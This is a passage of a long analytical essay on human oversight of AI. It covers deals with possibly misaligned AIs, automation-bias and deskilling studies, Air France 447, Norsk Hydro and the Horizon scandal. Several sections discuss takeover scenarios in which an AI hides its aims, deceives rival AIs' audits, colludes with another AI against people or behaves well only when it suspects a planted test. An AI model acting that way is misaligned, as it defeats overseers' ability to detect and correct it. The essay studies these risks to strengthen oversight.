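The AI would then be the one that has to trust a stronger partner. People could learn its secret aims, retrain it and pay it nothing. Finnveden agrees that negotiating is riskier for the AI than for people, because they may get private information out of it, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. He supports the proposal that the company promise to compensate the AI for this risk.

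He also thinks much of a deal's value could come from what people learned. If a model that everybody trusted accepted a serious offer and revealed that it was misaligned, that might be almost as alarming as catching it misbehaving. People might then spend more on prevention and look for ways to slow down together. In the president's case, such an offer could have led the AI to reveal its real aim before he staged his coup. But if the AI expected to do better through the coup, it could have turned down the offer and kept quiet.

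Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose legal rights for AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that without such rights, people and advanced AIs may each have reason to attack first. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for harm, both sides could make many small trades and would have more to lose from a conflict. But courts can protect people in these trades only if someone can enforce a judgment against the AI, so the proposal would help more before an AI escapes than after.

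### Lasting dependence and rival AIs

An AI may need its partners for longer than this view expects. Finnveden notes that an AI might have to keep some people loyal early in a takeover to do physical work that its robots can't. Attacking people could also be difficult and provoke more opposition. The partners would keep some leverage while the AI needed them, provided they could refuse together and the AI couldn't easily replace them.

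Dependence of this kind has sometimes lasted for centuries. Japan's shoguns held most of the power for much of the period between 1192 and 1868, but they kept seeking the emperor's formal appointment. Samurai from rival domains led the fight that brought down the shogunate, and they claimed to be restoring imperial rule. The young Emperor Meiji was valuable to them because he still held the office, so a title can be worth keeping even after the power behind it has gone.

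Rival AIs might improve the president's position sooner. Suppose two AIs want the same land, and only he can sign it over. If the land is worth 60 to the first AI and 50 to the second, the first would have to offer him slightly more than 50 to outbid the second, even if he had no chance of defeating either in a revolt. But if they agreed not to bid against each other, he could get nothing. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do something like this when they settle their differences at people's expense.

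In the scenario about the chief executive, people help to remove the competition. The AI Futures Project assumes that one company has a commanding lead, because a takeover would be harder if several companies were close together. The company's AI then helps to persuade the government to put all the country's computing power into one project. The bosses of rival companies are suspicious and have their own AIs audit the leading AI, but it is more capable than those AIs and deceives them. A leader who depends on rival AIs for his bargaining power would therefore have to stop any of them from getting far ahead, and be wary if one advised him to shut down the others.

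## Do people notice when a system they trust has failed?

The head of the benefit agency can't respond to a failure she doesn't know about. She might catch one by noticing that a particular refusal is wrong, or by realising that the adviser has become less reliable overall. Most experiments have tested whether people catch single errors, but a person can reject many wrong answers without realising that the system has broken down.

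### A robot in the smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment with a staged fire. A robot guided each volunteer to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. In later runs, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. The volunteers knew they were in a study, so some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

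*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they usually erred when the AI did. These figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals, which would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong so often.

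### A classifier that gets worse

The agency's problem is a system that fails after years of good work. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this in a single session. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that an AI classifier had been 96% accurate in testing. The researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine were correct in the first block of ten sounds, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also played one recording while showing a picture of another, as a further sign that something was wrong.

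Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though by the end it was getting everything wrong.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that participants rejected 58% of them. Yet most participants didn't report that the AI had failed.

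Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people harder to mislead by having them form a view first. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout. But in the last block, only 52% of their final answers, given after seeing the AI's, were correct, which is close to guessing. The group that saw the AI's answer first reached 65%. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in one block could be chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

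Apart from the mismatched pictures, the participants' main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. On a question with two possible answers, two judges disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If a person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree with probability

*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*).

The table gives the results for two listeners, one who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 60%.

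| Accuracy of the AI | Disagreement, listener right 80% of the time | Disagreement, listener right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 42% |
| 60% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 80% | 60% |

The better listener would go from disagreeing about one sound in four to four in five. The weaker listener's rate would change much less, which is hard to spot in blocks of ten. The agency head stopped reading files years ago, so she has no answers of her own to compare with the adviser's and gets no warning.

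Even a good listener who disagrees with the AI has to decide which of them is wrong, and many participants seem to have blamed themselves. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although the answers were no worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

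The participants could not examine a patient or check other test results, which might have helped them notice the AI's errors. But real failures can be subtler, and real doctors are often tired or short of time.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

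Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other cases.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. A physician might have done just as badly after reading the same mistakes in a colleague's notes, and the trial had no group that could rule this out. It also had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

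An earlier experiment supports the objection. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that physicians reading chest X-rays did worse with inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post on a Springer Nature research site, points out that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, but designers can change how an AI presents its advice.

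It makes little difference to the agency whether people are worse at catching a machine's errors than a colleague's, because the head misses the back-pay error either way. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If staff are just as easily misled by each other, a campaign to make them suspicious of AI would not address the underlying problem. A faulty AI adviser can also do more damage than a mistaken colleague because it makes the same error in every office that uses it.

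Physicians can sometimes tell good advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

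Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and the assistant was wrong. Whether they kept it seems to have depended largely on the citations. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have called a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

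*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar finding by Umerenkov and colleagues. Explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Likewise, if the head made the adviser attach evidence to every refusal, a clerk might take an attached payslip as proof that the refusal was right.

### Cognitive surrender

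*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to deference as defined here. Its three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

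In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 solved them with the option of consulting a chatbot. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were about 12 points more confident than those without it, and they weren't significantly less confident if it had given them more wrong answers.

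The third experiment was designed to make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also had to solve one puzzle without the chatbot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those from people who chose not to consult the chatbot.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
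|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers from 20% to 42%. But they also made people better at solving puzzles alone. People given pay and feedback scored about 19 points lower with a faulty chatbot than they would have alone, compared with about 12 points lower for people given neither. So although they caught more errors, they got no closer to their unaided performance. This comparison is rough because it uses only one unaided puzzle per person. The experiment also can't show whether the pay or the feedback had the larger effect.

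The 80% figure probably exaggerates surrender. The faulty chatbot gave the same wrong answer that many people would have reached anyway, and more than half of the answers were wrong even without it. Someone who already thought the ball cost ten cents might have asked the chatbot and felt reassured. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of how much it misled people.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 12% right when it was wrong, compared with 20% for similar users without a time limit. The agency head works under similar time pressure every Monday. Of the 485 participants, 170 used the chatbot once or never, and its errors made no clear difference to their accuracy. People with more trust in AI used it more and were more likely to follow its advice.

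### What people do in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people rely on AI outside experiments, using 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, at the time of the study.

In this study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to an AI or losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these. Transcripts rarely reveal what somebody really values, so the study mostly measures "disempowerment potential". This covers conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and those in which the user leaves moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

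One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot is a severe case for beliefs. A user who says she trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance is a severe case for value judgements.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgements and those involving actions were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations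 a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

They also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of it. Most of these users kept believing it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages it had drafted, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People may have noticed a bad message more easily because the recipient reacted, whereas a false belief about a conspiracy can go untested for years.

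Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This fits the assumption in Oberman's model that people who rely on an adviser approve of it more, but it doesn't show that reliance causes the approval.

Sharma and colleagues can't tell how often people miss an AI's failures, because they didn't check ordinary advice for mistakes and saw only what users typed in a single conversation. Someone who realised a month later that the chatbot had misled her would not be counted as having noticed, and someone who never realised might not be counted at all. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

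The grading is also rough. The second model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has four levels, so the model could grade a moderate case as severe and still be within one level. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year to late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings.

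### People who stop using the system

Other research finds that people give up on algorithms too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster.

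The difference may depend on whether people find out what happened. Dietvorst's participants could compare the forecasts with the results. The physicians listening to heart sounds had to judge the AI without seeing results, and Shaw and Nave found that people rejected many more wrong answers when they had feedback and a reason to care. But feedback is not always enough. Half of Robinette's volunteers had just seen the robot go wrong, but they still followed it, perhaps because they were in a hurry and had no better guide.

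The agency head gets almost no feedback on the adviser's mistakes. A fraud check may later find a tenant who shouldn't have been paid, but a tenant who was wrongly refused may just fall behind with the rent without the agency hearing about it.

Abandoning a model that still outperforms people is a mistake, and it is different from noticing a failure. Someone who distrusted every AI would reject the adviser's advice in its good weeks as well as its bad ones. The agency needs people who trust the adviser less when it gets worse.

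Some professionals barely use the advice they are offered. In the TRICORDER trial, reported in 2026, many general practices used an AI stethoscope little or not at all. They can't have relied on it too much, but doctors may have found the device inconvenient rather than doubted it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 performed strongly by itself, so the physicians apparently left some good advice unused.

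Doctors treating real patients may also be harder to sway than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical work, where the researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. The result doesn't show that the doctors would have caught an error, because a doctor who hardly looks at an assessment won't notice that it is wrong.

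Electrocardiogram machines, an older technology, provide a more direct measure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which the machines wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. They therefore corrected about three-quarters of the errors, a much higher share than in most of the experiments. However, the clinicians could read the trace themselves, and the agency head has nothing comparable on her list.

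### Remedies that researchers have tried

Judging before seeing the advice did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but this average improvement doesn't show that either order helps people notice when a system is failing.

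Judging first could still help the institution, because it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then checking how often people changed from right to wrong. Few participants in the heart-sound study noticed when the AI's accuracy fell to 60% in the second block, but their own first answers held steady, so a hospital keeping these records would probably have seen a jump in disagreements between those answers and the AI's.

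People can notice an AI's errors by comparing its answers with their own first answers, but only while theirs are independent of the AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In one experiment, the errors didn't decrease with further practice. If an AI adviser wrongly counts back-pay as income, a clerk who learned to assess claims by watching it might do the same, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

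Another approach is to warn people about particular cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious, deliberately inserted errors. The design partly repeated their earlier trial, but the treatment group now also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

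Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be quite small. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

The warnings also depend on other AI models being able to detect the error. The researchers planted mistakes that another model had a fair chance of catching. If all three models made the same mistake as the adviser, as a second adviser might, the agency head would see a green light beside every wrong refusal and might check even less than before.

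### Finding out in ordinary work

Records of past failures can't show how often people notice failures, because unnoticed ones aren't recorded. Researchers need another way to know when the system was wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the cases people review and measuring how many they catch. Airport security already does this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

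The agency could add fifty made-up refusals to its files over a few months and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught thirty, their catch rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 points. The agency would have to run the test during normal work and not tell reviewers which weeks contained the planted cases, since people who expect a test may read more carefully.

Planted errors also test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Reviewers might catch every refusal with a missing payslip and still accept the back-pay error, because nobody had foreseen that employers would change their reports. To find such errors, a panel could reassess a random sample of old decisions without seeing what the adviser or the reviewers had decided. This could show when the adviser got worse and how long people took to notice.

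An organisation may notice a failure even if its members are quite bad at spotting one. Suppose the back-pay error affects one claim in fifty and clerks recheck 200 random claims a month. The sample will almost certainly include at least one wrong refusal. If each clerk recognises a wrong refusal only one time in five, about the rate for people without pay or feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the chance that somebody catches at least one that month is still 55%. Over three months it rises to 91%. But unless somebody collects these reports and sees that they have the same cause, the clerks will correct a few claims and the adviser will keep making the error.

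All of these experiments concern breakdowns, and none tested people against a system that was trying to avoid detection. An AI that had escaped its operators' control might avoid detection by behaving well whenever it suspected that a case was planted.

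## Can people still do the work without the system?

Suppose the head of the benefit agency discovers the back-pay error, and the maintenance firm switches the adviser off that afternoon. Her influence now depends on staff who must assess two thousand claims from the rulebook by Monday, though they haven't done this work regularly for six years.

### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the jobs left to people in automated factories and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it goes wrong. The operator then has to handle rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to keep operators in practice. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because by then something is probably wrong with the process.

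An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct himself. After years of watching a system do the work, the experienced operator may lose this fine control and perform like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether something is wrong with the process or he misjudged his own last action.

The operator also forgets how the process works. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute for that experience.

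Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for this. A clerk at the agency might remember the whole rulebook but not know that employers changed their wage reports in the spring.

These losses can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The agency's four senior clerks are like those earlier operators, so its fallback may look sound until they retire.

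She thought that a process should shut itself down after a failure if stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so someone or something has to keep it stable. A housing benefit system can't simply shut down either, though the agency has days or weeks to act, while a pilot may have seconds.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, attributes the start of the accident to ice crystals that probably blocked the probes measuring airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a back-up mode called alternate law, which no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air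 at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

The captain had left for his rest break a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were at the controls. They soon realised they had lost their speed readings. The procedure for this was to hold the nose at a set angle and the engines at a set power, which would have kept the aircraft flying safely while they worked out what was wrong. Instead, the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, losing speed.

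A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling fast. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The crew never recognised the stall, and the warning system made it harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning restarted, so the right action seemed to cause the warning.

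The investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They recommended that regulators require regular exercises in manual flying, including recognising and recovering from a stall at high altitude. They also wanted simulator training to include more surprises.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The autopilot handed the aircraft back to the co-pilots in conditions they had hardly ever handled themselves, and they had no time to work out what was happening. But practice in ordinary manual flying might not have saved them, because their main failure was not understanding the situation. Such a handover can succeed, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

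The case is weaker evidence about AI. The autopilot disconnected when it lost reliable data, as its designers intended, whereas the faulty benefit adviser kept producing lists. The autopilot also didn't give the crew wrong advice or resist them.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medicine provides more direct evidence about AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how well doctors performed without this help after they had begun using it.

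Researchers looked back at the records of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

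The study compared different patients in the two periods and did not assign them at random. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. But Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that also covered the mammogram experiment, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

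Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, fewer than they had found unaided in the first. This difference could be due to chance. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

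Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They averaged more than 27 years of experience and were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. Three months seems a short time for them to forget how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be bad for patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

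In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is harmful only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure where the doctors' effort went. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as generating hypotheses rather than settling the question.

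A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal, but the last group of patients was older and the adjusted figures showed no lasting change.

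The trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Alternatively, losing the AI may not have affected their experienced doctors, because it had never improved their results and they may have paid it little attention. The 95% confidence interval for these doctors runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting decline. A lasting fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, though the two studies measured different things.

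Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, report on a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. This result is harder to reconcile with the Polish study, because the Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could have hidden some deskilling.

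### Overseers of AI agents

The colonoscopy AI highlights things on a screen, whereas an AI agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or sending messages, and may ask a person to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this arrangement weakens the people it relies on.

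They point out that the person approving an agent's work is usually also its user, with a job to finish. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them and keeps asking for permission, so she starts approving requests without much thought. She also no longer gathers evidence or works through problems herself, which gives her less practice in the judgement that approval requires. A beginner may never acquire that judgement. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to write in an unfamiliar language may be able to approve the code but not to repair it.

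Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent is doing well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward agents for producing more such output, which makes careful checking even less likely. This loop can weaken users without anyone intending it. Oberman's model has a similar loop, but its adviser deliberately cultivates reliance to win approval later.

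The loop is a hypothesis from a position paper. Some of the paper's evidence comes from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and from early laboratory work. Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust, which is plausible but doesn't show that skills are already disappearing.

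Their remedies cover both the design of agents and the organisation of work:

- Developers can make the user record her own view before she sees the agent's, or group related actions so that she reviews them together.
- They can limit what an agent may do without permission, so that it interrupts her only for decisions that need a person.
- Employers can schedule breaks, and rotate staff between work with AI and the same work without it.
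- They can require people to do the underlying task unaided at regular intervals.
- They can keep oversight away from anyone who benefits from a quick approval, and stop rewarding staff for volume alone.

Many of these measures are meant to help people notice errors, and recording a view first did little for the doctors listening to heart sounds. Rotation and unaided work are more directly relevant to skill. But the Polish doctors were already alternating between days with AI and days without it when their detection rate fell, so if the AI caused the fall, alternating alone did not prevent it.

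### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

On 19 March 2019, attackers encrypted computers across the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. It disconnected its plants from the network and kept as much production going as it could by hand. Staff worked from paper, and retired employees returned to some plants to help run them using the old methods.

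Hydro's smelters carried on with little disruption, but the division that presses aluminium into shapes ran at about half its capacity in the first days. That division's building-products business was nearly at a standstill a week after the attack. Hydro estimated that the attack cost it up to 650 million kroner, or about $75 million, in the first half of the year.

Hydro could fall back on manual work because everyone could see that the computers had failed, many of the machines could run without them, and enough people knew how to run those machines. Some knew only because they had worked there before the systems arrived. Hydro also had back-ups from which to rebuild its computers, so it needed manual work for only a limited time.

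The agency would find it harder than Hydro did to work without its system. Hydro lost orders, records and settings in the attack, but most of its workers had been running their machines the day before. The benefit adviser had replaced the clerks' judgement, which was central to their job. The agency also has less freedom than a company to choose whom to serve first, because every tenant who qualifies has a right to be paid.

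### Whether practice keeps the skill

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that suggestion was "laughable", she wrote, they had to have simulator practice instead. Operators could learn the basic behaviour of a process on a crude simulator, but they needed a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. No simulator could cover faults that nobody had foreseen, so operators should also learn general strategies for working out what is wrong. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

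Research on pilots suggests that manual skill depends on recent practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The pilots had not joined their fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

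Practice may matter more for keeping thinking skills than for keeping manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely did so in their jobs. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. The study is small, but its results are discouraging for the agency, where nearly all the work depends on thinking skills.

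The clerks could practise on closed claims whose correct outcomes are known, which would give them the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. They would also need some current claims, or they would miss changes such as the new wage reports. They could get these during the random weeks of unaided decisions that would also limit the head's reliance on the adviser. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The agency could do the same with its clerks to find out whether its fallback works before the system fails.

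Regular practice takes paid staff time, but without it an agency can build up a large backlog when the system fails. Suppose a practised clerk can assess 50 claims a week, so the agency needs forty clerks to handle 2,000. If the adviser fails and only the four senior clerks can do the work, the agency falls behind by 1,800 claims a week. If training another thirty-six takes twelve weeks, the backlog will reach 21,600, and it will remain there because the forty clerks can only keep up with new claims. Having forty employees each assess ten claims by hand every week would have kept them in practice, but it would have taken as much time as eight full-time clerks have. The ministry would have to pay for that time every year, including the years in which the adviser worked perfectly.

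There is less evidence on how quickly lost skills return. The doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, but the period after removal lasted for months, so the average could hide a dip in the first few weeks. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, even when they think they have forgotten it. That offers some hope for the senior clerks, though interpreting benefit law while tenants wait is a different task from memorising nonsense syllables, as Ebbinghaus did. A clerk who joined in the adviser's fifth year has nothing to relearn and would need the full training.

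## Does an institution let anyone overrule a system it has adopted?

Suppose the agency's clerks have kept in practice and one of them finds the back-pay error. Tenants still won't get their money until someone with the authority to change the adviser's decisions does so. Laboratory experiments can't show whether that would happen, because nobody in them answers to a minister or has a budget to protect. The scandals over the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system and the Australian government's Robodebt scheme provide better evidence. Neither system used modern AI, as Horizon kept branch accounts and Robodebt did simple arithmetic. But both institutions took a computer's figures as proof that people owed them money, and official inquiries later examined who could have stopped them.

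### Horizon

Self-employed postmasters run most British post offices. Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If there was less, the Post Office usually held the postmaster liable for the difference. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the computer. In 2015, for example, the screen froze while someone at the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000. Each further press of the key entered the delivery again. Horizon recorded £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

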